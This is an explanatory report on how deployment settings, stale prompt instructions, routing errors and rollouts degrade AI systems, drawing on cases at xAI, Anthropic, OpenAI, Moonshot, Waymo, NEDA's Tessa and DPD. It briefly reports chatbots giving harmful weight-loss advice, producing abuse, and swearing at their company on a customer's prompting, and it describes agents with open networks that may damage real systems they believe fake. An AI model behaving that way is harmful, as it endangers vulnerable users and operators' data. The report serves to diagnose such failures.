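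The old instructions probably played a large part, since the abuse surged after they returned and xAI named specific lines that would plausibly produce it. xAI says it didn't intend those instructions to be active. It did intend the weekend's lines, so if they contributed, the incident also involved a badly chosen setting, which is more awkward for the company to admit.

### Knight Capital's old trading code

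The best-documented precedent comes from automated trading and involved an ordinary program, not a learned model. Knight Capital, a US broker, used software to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the markets. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes an old function in that software called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg relied on a count of completed trades to stop once it had filled an order. In 2005 Knight moved the code that kept this count and did not retest Power Peg afterward.

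In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched it on. A technician missed one of the eight servers when installing the new code, and nobody checked the work. On August 1, orders with the flag ran correctly on seven servers but activated Power Peg on the eighth. Without a working count of filled shares, that server kept sending orders to the market. Knight made some 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and eventually lost more than $460 million on those trades.

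Knight had a warning before trading opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. While orders were still going out, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly. This made things worse, because flagged orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

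Power Peg followed its code exactly, so a single test in 2012 could have exposed the fault. A retired prompt instruction is harder to test because its effect depends on the conversation and can vary from run to run. Power Peg had worked when Knight last used it and became defective when engineers changed the code around it. An old instruction can likewise become unsafe if the operator has since replaced the model or rewritten the rest of the prompt, so its past record does not show that it is still safe. Grok's old instructions apparently joined a prompt that xAI had revised the day before.

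### Removing stale settings

The most direct remedy is to delete an instruction in the same change that replaces it. Version control stores every past state of the code, so anyone who needs the old instruction can still retrieve it. For old flags that are still in the code, *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025) explains that Google keeps a central list of those whose values have not changed for a long time and uses AI to delete the code they leave behind. Chandratre and Datar evaluated AI agents on 50 stale flags at DoorDash, and engineers accepted the agents' changes for 45 of them, some after minor revisions. The average cost was $4.79 per flag. In the other five cases, the agents missed part of the dead code and an engineer had to remove the rest.

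Cleaning up old flags can itself cause a misconfiguration. A flag's default value in the code may differ from its live value, and a tool that checks only the code could make the wrong value permanent. DoorDash's agents therefore look up the live value, and an engineer confirms it before the agents delete anything.

With expiry dates, clearing the backlog doesn't depend on people's memories. Kubernetes developers note beside a flag the version in which they plan to remove it, such as "remove in 1.36", but the note doesn't force anyone to act, and Tërnava found that the number of active flags there kept growing. DoorDash runs a daily check that assigns each stale flag to its creator as a task. The time limit has to suit the pace of change. Some of the text that returned to Grok in July had been in its published prompt less than two months earlier, so a 90-day rule might not have caught it.

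Deletion and expiry dates only help with text that somebody has identified as old. To find the rest, an operator has to inspect the prompt after the harness has assembled it. Dingler recommends recording the complete input and output of every model call, and counts any change to the templates or formatting code that shape the input as a change to the prompt. Before a release, engineers can run the old and new versions of the harness on the same sample of requests and compare the finished prompts line by line. On July 7, this comparison would have revealed eleven extra instructions if the sample had included posts that went through the updated code.

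Comparing text costs almost nothing because it requires no calls to the model. Evaluations do require calls, and Dingler blames their recurring cost for teams' neglect of testing. The comparison should also cover every server in use, since checking any of the seven correct servers at Knight would have found nothing wrong.

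## Mistaken parameters and default settings

The harness sends settings such as temperature alongside the prompt, and the server may apply others that appear nowhere in the request. Comparing finished prompts line by line would therefore not reveal a wrong value. When a request leaves out a setting, some program fills in a default, so the answers users get often depend on values they never chose or saw.

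### How temperature and top-k affect an answer

Softmax turns a model's scores into probabilities. It divides each token's score by the temperature, takes the exponential, and divides the result by the sum over all tokens. Suppose there are only three tokens. The natural next word scores 5, an acceptable alternative scores 3, and a stray word that would spoil the sentence scores 0.

At temperature 1, the three exponentials are 148.4, 20.1 and 1, which add up to 169.5, so the stray word's probability is 1/169.5, or 0.6%. At temperature 2, the scores shrink to 2.5, 1.5 and 0, the exponentials add up to 17.7, and the stray word's probability rises to 5.7%.

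| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token | Chance of at least one third token in 100 choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.004% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 11.8% | 0.6% | 45% |
| 2 | 69.0% | 25.4% | 5.7% | 99.7% |

The last column is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, where *p* is the third token's probability. This formula assumes 100 independent choices with the same scores, but in a real answer the scores change at every position and many thousands of tokens compete. Longer outputs are still more likely to contain a stray token. If a fault gives stray tokens a probability of 0.01% at each position, a 100-token answer has a 1% chance of containing at least one, and a 10,000-token chain of reasoning has a 63% chance.

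Top-k selection limits this risk. The server keeps the *k* tokens with the highest scores, discards the rest, and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. With *k* = 2, the stray word cannot appear at any temperature. Top-p selection, which keeps the most likely tokens up to a total probability, is less reliable because its effect depends on the temperature. With a top-p of 0.95, the first two tokens are enough to reach the threshold at temperature 1, since they hold 99.4% of the probability. At temperature 2 they hold only 94.3%, so the stray word can appear again if the server applies temperature before top-p, as many do.

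No single temperature is correct, and programs built for the same job use different defaults. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research group Epoch AI, compares four programs for running GPQA-Diamond, a test of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. The default temperature is 0 in one program, 0.5 in two, and 1 in the other. When Epoch AI varied the temperature and the wording of the prompt for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Chance could explain that spread on such a short test. Moderate changes in temperature may therefore do little harm to multiple-choice answers, but this result is weak evidence about long programs or essays.

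### Server faults in token selection

Even with correct settings, a model can misbehave if the server computes token probabilities wrongly. This happened to Claude starting on August 25, 2025, when a TPU misconfiguration put Thai and Chinese characters into English answers and syntax errors into code. Anthropic traced the fault to a speed optimization that occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been unlikely. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, but not customers who used Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services.

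Anthropic did not name the setting. Restoring the old configuration ended the errors, which is consistent with a misconfiguration, but undoing a faulty code change would have had the same result. The list Anthropic first gave its customers also omitted the fault. *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on Anthropic's status page, describes two resolved faults in its September 9 entry. Their dates and models match the misrouted requests of the same weeks and a bug in top-k selection.

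The top-k bug was in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the TPU. Claude is too large for one chip, so finding the most probable tokens requires sorting values across many chips. Anthropic used an approximate version of top-k because it was much faster than an exact one. The approximation was supposed to err only among the least probable tokens, but for certain batch sizes (numbers of requests processed together) and model configurations it could drop the most probable one. In the example at temperature 1, dropping the first token would leave the second with 95% of the probability and the third with 4.7%, eight times its proper share. Most of the resulting text would still be fluent, because the second most probable token is usually reasonable.

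Claude's software computed token probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but the TPU's processors work natively with 32 bits. A compiler flag, on by default, let the compiler switch some operations to the higher precision. Two steps that should have agreed on the most probable token could then disagree, and the token was sometimes dropped. Engineers worked around this fault in December 2024. The workaround also hid a defect in approximate top-k, which surfaced when engineers rewrote the code without the workaround in late August 2025.

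The bug was hard to pin down because the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Engineers confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change there on September 4. They rolled back the change for Opus 3 on September 12, after noticing that users' complaints fit the same pattern. They never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there as a precaution. Anthropic then switched to exact top-k, which had become fast enough to use, and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

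This is a borderline case of misconfiguration, because the defect was a software bug but the precision flag was an inherited default. Running Claude on three families of chips also gave Anthropic more configurations to get right. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Philipp Schmid, an engineer at Google DeepMind, who wondered whether the flexibility was worth the harm to development speed and customers.

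ChatGPT had a more obvious failure on February 20, 2024, when it began producing nonexistent words and incomplete sentences. Inquirer Technology's *ChatGPT cranks out gibberish for hours* (2024) reports that the problem lasted into the next day. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), an entry on the company's status page, attributes the failure to an optimization that introduced a bug into the step where the model chooses the numbers that represent tokens. Tokens next to each other in the numbered list can be unrelated, so a slightly wrong number can produce a completely wrong word.

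The problem occurred because kernels, small programs that do the model's arithmetic on graphics chips, gave incorrect results in "certain GPU configurations". OpenAI did not explain whether those configurations were mistaken or were legitimate but unsupported by the new code. The wording suggests the latter, which would make this a software bug that appeared only under some settings. OpenAI identified the problem seven minutes after announcing its investigation and was monitoring the service a little over an hour later. The diagnosis was quick partly because the output was obviously abnormal.

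### Reasoning settings in Claude Code

The two reasoning faults in Claude Code in spring 2026 were in the harness, so developers who called Claude directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium, partly to shorten waits and partly to make users' allowances last longer. A message in the program explained the change, and anyone could go back to high effort with a command.

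As complaints about the agent's intelligence came in, Anthropic added a notice at startup and a visible effort selector, but most users stayed at medium effort. Although users could change the setting, the company had in effect chosen it for them. Customers told Anthropic that they would rather start with more intelligence and choose less effort for simple tasks. On April 7 the company restored the high default, and it gave Opus 4.7, released later that month, an even higher one.

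Anthropic deliberately cut effort to medium and later judged this a poor choice. The complaints are imperfect evidence for that judgment, because people who were happy with faster answers had little reason to write in. The second fault began on March 26 and affected the same two models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so some users who blamed the lower setting during the last twelve days before Anthropic restored high effort may have been noticing the other problem.

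That problem came from an attempt to make conversations more efficient to resume. Processing a long history takes a lot of computation, so the server caches the processed form of recent input and reuses it when the next request begins with the same text. After a period of inactivity, it discards the cached copy and must process the history again. Anthropic's engineers reasoned that if a user returned after more than an hour, the cached copy would be gone anyway, and removing old reasoning from the request would leave less to process. They used an API option that keeps only the most recent block of reasoning.

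The program kept applying this option on every later turn, so the loss could reach the task in progress. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, the program treated it as a new turn and discarded even the reasoning behind the current step. Claude became forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Requests also failed to match the cached copy because the history kept changing. Anthropic believes this is why some customers reached their usage limits faster than expected, so a change meant to reduce computation probably increased it.

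The server would not have reported this bug as an error, because each request correctly used a supported option. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested versions meant for the public. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

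### The same weights on different hosts

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can run them and sell access. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) counted 29 such hosts on one Chinese platform in late 2025, 23 of which offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. Their prices tended to be close to the developer's, but they differed more in speed, how much text the model could take in, and how they reported errors. Hosts also choose their own serving software, chat template and default settings, so comparing them is a rough natural experiment on the effects of configuration, provided they really run the published weights.

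A faulty chat template can prevent a model from making most of its tool calls. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to run Kimi K2, an open model from Moonshot AI, on vLLM. In Moonshot's tool-calling test of 4,000 requests, the model made 1,286 tool calls on Moonshot's own API, all in the correct format, but only 248 on vLLM, of which 218 were valid.

Most of the failures occurred because the input lacked a marker that opens the model's turn. Kimi's template adds this marker to the end of the input only if the serving software passes it the option to do so. For security reasons, vLLM passed only options that the template function explicitly declared. The function did not declare this one, so vLLM silently dropped it. Without the marker, the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying to the user.

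Two smaller faults remained after that repair. vLLM turned empty messages into a different data structure, which made the template insert a piece of program code into the prompt. vLLM's tool-call parser was also too strict. If an earlier call in the conversation had an identifier in an unfamiliar format, Kimi sometimes copied that format into a new call, which vLLM then rejected even though it was otherwise valid. Moonshot's own API avoids this by renaming old identifiers before the model receives them.

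The corrected template raised the number of valid calls to about 1,000 (the engineer gives both 971 and 1,007). More than 300 calls were still invalid, some because the model tried to use tools unavailable in that request. Moonshot's API prevents this with a component that stops the model from generating the name of an unavailable tool. Part of the reliability that customers attributed to Kimi K2 therefore came from software that Moonshot had not released with the weights.

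Users of a later Kimi model, K2 Thinking, reported strange benchmark scores. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of them to misused decoding parameters, the settings that control how the model chooses tokens. Moonshot responded by making its API enforce a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 whenever the model reasons before answering. It also released the Kimi Vendor Verifier, a set of tests that hosts can use to compare their results with Moonshot's.

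An earlier version of those tests showed a difference between hosts that a check for invalid tool calls would miss. In results from November 15, 2025, Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* lists 1,958 tool calls by K2 Thinking on the company's API and 1,703, or 13% fewer, at Fireworks, another host. Every call was valid at both. Moonshot's own faster service differed from its standard one by only 26 calls, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap at Fireworks. The results do not identify the cause or establish that fewer calls made the answers worse. Moonshot also competes with these hosts to sell access, which gives it a reason to publicize their shortcomings.

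In August 2025 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ran gpt-oss-120b at several hosts on AIME 2025, a 30-problem mathematics exam, and requested high reasoning effort each time. Six commercial hosts had median scores of 93.3%, or 28 problems, while Microsoft's Azure had 80%, or 24 (Willison, 2025, *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*). A Microsoft employee explained that Azure was running an old version of vLLM that ignored the effort setting, so every request defaulted to medium. After Microsoft updated the software, Azure also scored 93.3%.

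This is unusually good evidence that a setting caused the difference, because an outsider measured the score before and after the repair. The customer had requested the right effort setting, but the host's software discarded it without returning an error. Epoch AI later found a similar fault in requests sent to Amazon's Bedrock service through OpenRouter, a company that forwards requests to many hosts. Bedrock did not receive the correct effort setting, and gpt-oss performed the same at all three effort levels.

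Limits on answer length can also differ from what a host advertises. Epoch AI found that three hosts cut answers off at a lower maximum than it had requested. This was one of several faults that caused large gaps in scores between hosts. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that GLM-4.6, an open model, scored about 80% on GPQA-Diamond at the best hosts and below 40% at two others. Part of the gap reflects overloaded or broken servers, because Epoch AI marked a question wrong if the request still failed after up to three retries.

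Hosts can also quantize a model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory and computation. This is partly a configuration choice, but it also changes the model, because rounding alters the weights that training produced. In the August 2025 comparison, a heavily compressed version of gpt-oss-120b from CompactifAI scored 36.7%. Its developer had advertised the compression, so the low score came from a product decision rather than a mistaken setting.

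Ordinary quantization usually reduces accuracy less. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) measured gpt-oss-120b at 19 endpoints, each a particular version offered by a particular host. Six used 8-bit numbers and thirteen used 16-bit numbers. The 8-bit versions scored 5.5 points lower on the mathematics test MATH-500 and 9 points lower on AIME 2025, but a quick general-knowledge test showed no gap. Rounding errors may affect long calculations more than short factual answers, but the two groups could also have differed in other settings.

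The absolute scores in that comparison should be treated with caution. The best endpoint in Gao and colleagues' test scored 51% on AIME 2025, whereas Artificial Analysis had measured 93.3% for the same model. Such a large gap probably comes from the testers' own settings, perhaps a lower reasoning effort or a shorter limit on answers. The paper also gives the largest gap between endpoints on that exam as 12.5 points in the text but 9.5 in a table. The direction of the difference between 8-bit and 16-bit versions is more credible than its exact size.

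Several studies from 2026 tried to establish whether hosts run the model they advertise, and also documented how much hosts' configurations vary. *API-TAIL* (2026) examined endpoints for two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. It classed 26 as plain and separated out 10 others that used roughly 4-bit weights, added their own system prompt or ignored the requested temperature. Even a model developer's own endpoint applied a presence penalty of about 1.5, which lowers the score of every token that has already appeared. At temperature 1, subtracting 1.5 from a token's score cuts its probability relative to tokens that haven't appeared to 22% of its former value, which could make a coding assistant less likely to reuse a variable's name.

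Mistaken settings can make an unchanged model look like a different one. Miao (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, found that overriding the configuration could cause a statistical identity test to reject a model with the same weights. Different output is therefore weaker evidence of different weights. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) compared seven routes to one model and found that all six third-party routes differed measurably from the official API, while a second sample from the official API did not. The test used only 12 contexts and cannot distinguish a different model from different settings. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier audit in which a third of the tested Llama endpoints deviated from the reference weights, but those deviations may also reflect different settings.

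Many of these differences would not count as misconfigurations. A host that sells a cheaper 8-bit version is running what it intended, even if it should have told its customers. Azure's failure to apply the effort setting does count, since Microsoft fixed it as soon as the cause was known. For most of the other hosts, outsiders cannot tell whether a setting was chosen to save money or set by mistake.

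### A damage score in a driverless car

A wrong value in a driverless car's software can cause a collision. On May 21, 2024, an empty Waymo car in Phoenix struck a wooden utility pole in an alley while pulling over at low speed. The collision damaged the car but injured nobody. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which the company filed with the US road safety regulator, says the car's perception system could give such a pole a low "damage score". The filing does not define the term, but it presumably means an estimate of the harm from hitting an object. A car needs such an estimate to avoid braking hard for a plastic bag, but a low score for a pole would make the car less likely to steer away from it.

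For the low score to lead to a collision, the pole also had to stand within the road's boundaries and in the car's intended path. The map had to show no hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface, and there could be no other object nearby that the car would avoid. Waymo's filing covers software and maps dating back to March 2022, so the weakness may have existed for two years before these conditions coincided in Phoenix.

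The recall covered 672 vehicles. Waymo had updated their software by June 3 and given them all a corrected map by June 6. Because a collision required all the conditions at once, either correction should have prevented one with this pole. Making both also protected the cars against a similar pole with only one of the two errors. Waymo's later *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes another problem with the cars' priorities, in which they could enter freeway construction zones while trying to avoid other hazards.

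It is uncertain whether the pole's damage score was a configuration fault. According to The Robot Report, Waymo described the score as a software error but did not report the cause in its filing. The score was a mistaken parameter if engineers had assigned a low value to a class of objects by hand, but a model error if a trained network had estimated it from the car's sensors. The missing road edge is easier to classify, because Waymo supplied the map to the driving system as data and could correct it without retraining anything.

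## Routing errors and faulty rollouts

A user can get worse answers because a request went to a server meant for other work, even if every server has the right settings. Answers can also get worse while an operator, or a company that supplies its software, replaces one version of a product with another. Users then have different experiences depending on when they sent their requests and which servers handled them.

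### How operators divide traffic

Cost is one reason to use a router, the software that decides where each request goes. *Smart routing for AI applications* (Lambert, 2026) gives October 2026 prices of $0.50 per million output tokens for Claude Haiku 5.5 and $20 for Claude Opus, so sending easy questions to the smaller model saves a lot of money. The simplest routers follow fixed rules based on information that comes with the request. Others use a small classifier or a full language model to judge what the request needs. A router can also try the cheaper model first, then a stronger one if necessary.

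Braintrust, a company whose software forwards requests to AI providers, describes how fixed routing rules can fail when several providers use the same model name for different installations. A request may then reach an installation that accepts less text than the customer expected, but the customer at least gets an error message. If a classifier routes the requests and underestimates how hard a question is, it will send the question to a weaker model, which answers it without returning an error message.

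Routing can also be sticky, meaning that follow-up requests tend to go to the server that handled the earlier request. This can save computation because that server may still have the conversation cached.

In a rollout, the operator moves traffic from an old version to a new one. It can update a few servers at a time, or run both versions and gradually increase the new one's share of traffic, often starting with a small group called a canary. If the new version misbehaves, the operator can move traffic back, as OpenAI did with an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025. Until the rollout ends, people using the system at the same time may get different configurations.

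### From a small share of requests to many users

If a router misdirects each request independently with probability *p*, a user who sends *n* requests has a 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of having at least one misdirected. When *p* is 0.8%, that chance is 8% for 10 requests, 33% for 50, and 80% for 200. Programmers who use coding agents are especially exposed, because an agent calls the model at every step of a task.

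Sticky routing concentrates the same number of errors on fewer people. In the table's hypothetical example, every user sends 50 requests and the router misdirects 0.8% of all requests on average.

| How long each routing choice lasts | Users with at least one misdirected request | Average number of misdirected requests per affected user |
|---|---|---|
| One request | 33% | 1.2 |
| A conversation of 10 requests | 3.9% | 10.2 |
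| All 50 requests | 0.8% | 50 |

An operator that counts only misdirected requests would see 0.8% in all three cases, but the effect on users differs greatly. A user can easily overlook one weak answer among fifty, but ten in a row can ruin a piece of work. Asking again in the same conversation doesn't help, because the new request goes to the same server.

### Claude requests on the wrong servers

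In August 2025 Anthropic was preparing to let its Sonnet 4 model accept up to a million tokens at once and had configured some servers for this. On August 5 a routing error began sending shorter requests to those servers, at first affecting about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29 engineers made a routine load-balancing change that unintentionally sent many more short requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

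About 30% of the Claude Code users who were active in the period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Anthropic did not specify whether the period began on August 5 or only when the problem grew, but the figure is plausible in either case. If errors are independent and occur at a rate of 0.8%, a user has a 30% chance of at least one misrouted request after about 44 requests, which a coding agent can make in a single long task. With sticky routing, one routing choice might apply to a whole session, so reaching 30% would take longer, but at the peak rate of 16% two sessions would be enough.

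The 30% figure doesn't measure how severely the error affected each user. A user with one misdirected message counts the same as one who spent days on the wrong server. Anthropic acknowledged that sticky routing had affected some users more severely, but it did not give a breakdown.

Customers who used Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services had much less trouble, as Anthropic's figures for each platform show.

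| Platform | Misrouting began | Share of requests affected | Correction complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own services | August 5 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | September 16 |
| Amazon Bedrock | August 12 | 0.18% at the peak | September 18 |
| Google Cloud's Vertex AI | August 27 | Less than 0.0004% | September 16 |

Anthropic began rolling out corrected routing logic on September 4. On September 9, it told customers that the Sonnet 4 problem had lasted from August 5 to September 4 and was resolved, but the correction did not reach all of Anthropic's own services until a week after that notice. Most traffic may have been going to the right servers by September 9, but a customer who still got poor answers after reading the notice would have had reason to look for another cause.

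Anthropic did not explain why short requests got worse answers on the long-context servers. One possible cause is a method engineers use to extend a model to longer text, which rescales the numbers that encode each token's position. Some software for open models applies the same rescaling to short texts, which can reduce quality. Whether Anthropic's servers did this is unknown.

The incident combined an apparent software bug, since Anthropic repaired the routing "logic", with a deliberate load-balancing change that had an unforeseen side effect. As a result, sound model weights ran under settings intended for different requests.

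Average scores were unlikely to reveal the problem while it was small. If misdirected requests failed 10 percentage points more often than others, the overall failure rate would rise by only 0.08 points when the router misdirected 0.8% of requests, and by 1.6 points when it misdirected 16%. A test that engineers send straight to a correctly configured server would show no change, because it bypasses the router. Anthropic has since said it will run quality tests continuously on its live systems, and it gave this error as an example of what those tests should catch.

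Complaints surged on August 29, but Anthropic's staff did not immediately link them to that day's load-balancing change. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which left the engineers with fewer bad answers to examine. In the same weeks, misconfigured TPU servers put stray characters into Claude's answers, adding a second set of symptoms.

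The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some users suspected Anthropic of throttling Claude or quietly changing the model. The suspicion was reasonable. According to InfoQ, Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, acknowledged capacity problems through much of July and August. Anthropic denies that it deliberately degrades its models. The denial would still be true if Anthropic made the load-balancing change to use spare machines and lowered quality by accident. The company has not explained the purpose of the change.

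### GPT-5's broken switcher

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and many users were disappointed. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the "autoswitcher", the router that chose between GPT-5's fast and reasoning models, had been broken for much of the previous day, and that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" as a result. Willison (2025) and Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) both quoted the post. Altman did not say what happened to requests while the router was down, but his description fits a system that fell back on the fast model, even for questions that needed more thought.

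In the same post, Altman said that OpenAI was adjusting the switcher's "decision boundary", the point at which it chose one model over another. OpenAI apparently thought that the switcher chose the wrong model too often even when it was working. This problem was separate from the outage, since a badly placed boundary would keep sending some hard questions to the wrong model even after the outage was repaired.

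The post does not specify what caused the breakdown, so it could have been a wrong setting, a software bug or an overloaded server. It is hard to say how much of the disappointment the breakdown explains. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, blamed the router, but users were also unhappy about losing older models such as GPT-4o, and Axios noted that OpenAI had raised expectations very high. The outage lasted less than a day, so it cannot explain complaints about answers from later in the week.

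VentureBeat describes the router as assigning prompts to one of four variants of GPT-5 with an optional thinking mode. Users who got a poor answer had no easy way to tell whether it came from a weak variant or from the best one performing unusually badly. Altman promised to make it clearer which model was answering, and OpenAI soon let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*.

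OpenAI later removed the router for free users and subscribers to its $5 plan. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that these users now got GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series, by default. Unless they chose another model, their hard questions went to a fast one, much as presumably happened when the switcher broke. This time OpenAI intended the change, so it was a product decision rather than an accident, though users might dislike it.

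### Two routing problems in February 2026

On February 12, 2026, OpenAI engineers rolling out an update to an internal service behind ChatGPT unintentionally removed a configuration resource that the servers needed to route requests. Servers in the affected clusters, which carried most of ChatGPT's traffic, began rejecting requests. Successful conversation requests fell by about 35% between 1:20 and 1:25 p.m. Pacific time, according to OpenAI (2026). Some functions of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also failed.

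The same rollout then fixed the problem, because the new copies of the service started with the correct configuration. Engineers also moved traffic away from one cluster that was updating slowly, and the service had fully recovered by 1:40 p.m. OpenAI later changed its deployment settings so that an upgrade cannot delete required routing resources.

It also started work to let parts of the service fail without failing the whole request. This should make outages less disruptive, but if the service falls back to a weaker model or continues without a tool, the user gets a worse answer instead of an error, as probably happened with GPT-5's switcher. The operator then needs another way to notice the failure.

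Earlier the same day, a Codex subscriber who had chosen GPT-5.3-Codex noticed that it had become much slower and felt different. The subscriber turned on detailed logging and found an entry that listed GPT-5.2 as the model that had answered, then posted the entry in *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the forum Hacker News. The entry is from 12:41 p.m. Pacific time, 39 minutes before the outage began, so the outage was not the cause.

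A more likely explanation is a safety measure in which OpenAI moved users off GPT-5.3-Codex if automated checks flagged their activity as a possible cybersecurity risk. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one participant complained of false alarms and quoted guidance from OpenAI. In it, OpenAI said that it planned to add notices for rerouted users, and that developers using the API would get an error message rather than being rerouted. Under the same policy, a flagged user could therefore get a clear refusal in one product and an unannounced change of model in another.

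The evidence for this case is thin, consisting of a single user's log and forum posts. The subscriber had to read the log to discover the rerouting, and it shows which model answered but not why. If the checks correctly flagged the subscriber, the rerouting worked as OpenAI intended. If they flagged harmless work, a faulty classifier or a badly chosen threshold caused a misrouting.

### Tessa, the eating-disorder chatbot

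An operator that buys a chatbot from another company may not control its rollouts. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US nonprofit, offered a chatbot called Tessa that ran on software from the company Cass. Futurism describes it as a guide to a course on body positivity that was never meant for people in crisis. Tessa could originally give only a limited number of prewritten responses. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a professor at Washington University's medical school who helped create Tessa, said in an NPR broadcast published by Connecticut Public (2023) that "by design, it couldn't go off the rails."

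In late May 2023, NEDA announced that its chatbot, Tessa, would replace its helpline staff. Less than a week later, it took Tessa offline, saying the chatbot might have given harmful information (Morris, 2023, *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*). Tessa had given people weight-loss tips, including advice to cut up to 1,000 calories a day. According to Gizmodo, psychologist Alexis Conason tried the chatbot, got similar answers, and wrote that they would "further promote the eating disorder".

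Cass had changed the software. Its chief executive, Michiel Rauws, told NPR that a "systems upgrade" the year before had added an "enhanced question and answer feature", which used generative AI to compose new responses. Rauws said NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, replied that nobody had told NEDA about the changes and that it "would not have approved them" (NPR, published by WYSU, 2023).

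The two accounts are compatible. A contract can entitle a customer to upgrades without requiring the supplier to announce each one, and a customer may not realize that an improved question-and-answer feature will give users text no expert has written. If Cass never told NEDA about the feature, Tessa's configuration differed from what its operator intended, but if NEDA knowingly accepted it, the fault was a bad choice by NEDA.

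The upgrade very likely caused the harmful advice. A program limited to prewritten answers cannot give a weight-loss tip unless somebody has written one, and Thompson said in a statement quoted by Michigan Public (2023) that the experts behind Tessa would never have done that. Thompson had an interest in blaming the supplier, but the statement fits Fitzsimmons-Craft's account of the original design.

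About 2,500 people had used Tessa, but Gizmodo reported that outsiders could not tell how many of them had received the advice. If Cass added the feature in 2022, as NPR's written story implies, it could have been in use for at least five months before NEDA shut Tessa down. NEDA's researchers had tested the rule-based version, so their results did not show whether the new version was safe.

### DPD's swearing chatbot

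In January 2024 a customer of the delivery firm DPD got its support chatbot to swear and to write a haiku criticizing the company. DPD switched off the AI part of the chatbot and told reporters that "an error occurred after a system update yesterday" (Gregory, 2024, *Delivery firm’s AI chatbot swears at customer and criticises company*; Fortune, 2024). According to Silicon UK's *DPD Disables AI Chatbot After It Swears At Customer*, DPD added that it had used AI in its chat successfully for a number of years.

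DPD's statement did not specify what the update had changed. The update might have introduced a new model, removed an instruction against swearing or disabled a filter. The customer had asked the chatbot to swear and to criticize the firm, so it might also have complied with such requests before the update. Years without a public incident are weak evidence against this, because most people looking for a parcel don't make such requests.

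The evidence that the update caused the misbehavior is therefore weaker for DPD than for Tessa, whose old program could not compose new text. For DPD, the evidence is the timing and the company's word. A direct test would have been to give the customer's requests to the version that ran before the update. If that version had also sworn, the update would not have been the cause, and restoring the old version would not have solved the problem.

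## Agents given the wrong permissions or the wrong test environment

An agent's mistakes can take effect before anyone reads about them, unlike Tessa's weight-loss tips, which could harm only someone who read and followed them. The damage depends largely on the agent's permissions.

### How a false statement becomes an action

Either the harness or the computer that holds a file can block an agent's attempt to delete it. If neither does, the file is deleted, even if the agent was wrong about what it was. For example, an agent that mistakes a live database for a disposable copy can do little damage with read-only access, but can destroy the data if it has permission to delete.

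When an operator writes in a prompt that an agent has no internet access, this changes what the model expects but does not block access. This is dangerous when the network is open, because the agent can affect real systems while believing that it can't.

| What the operator tells the agent | If the network is closed | If the network is open |
|---|---|---|
| There is no internet access | Attempts to connect fail | The agent can reach real systems and has a reason to think they are fake |
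| There is internet access, with stated limits | Attempts to connect fail, and the agent may waste time on them | The agent can reach real systems and knows which to leave alone |
| There is internet access, with no stated limits | Attempts to connect fail, and the agent may waste time on them | The agent can reach real systems and has to guess which to leave alone |

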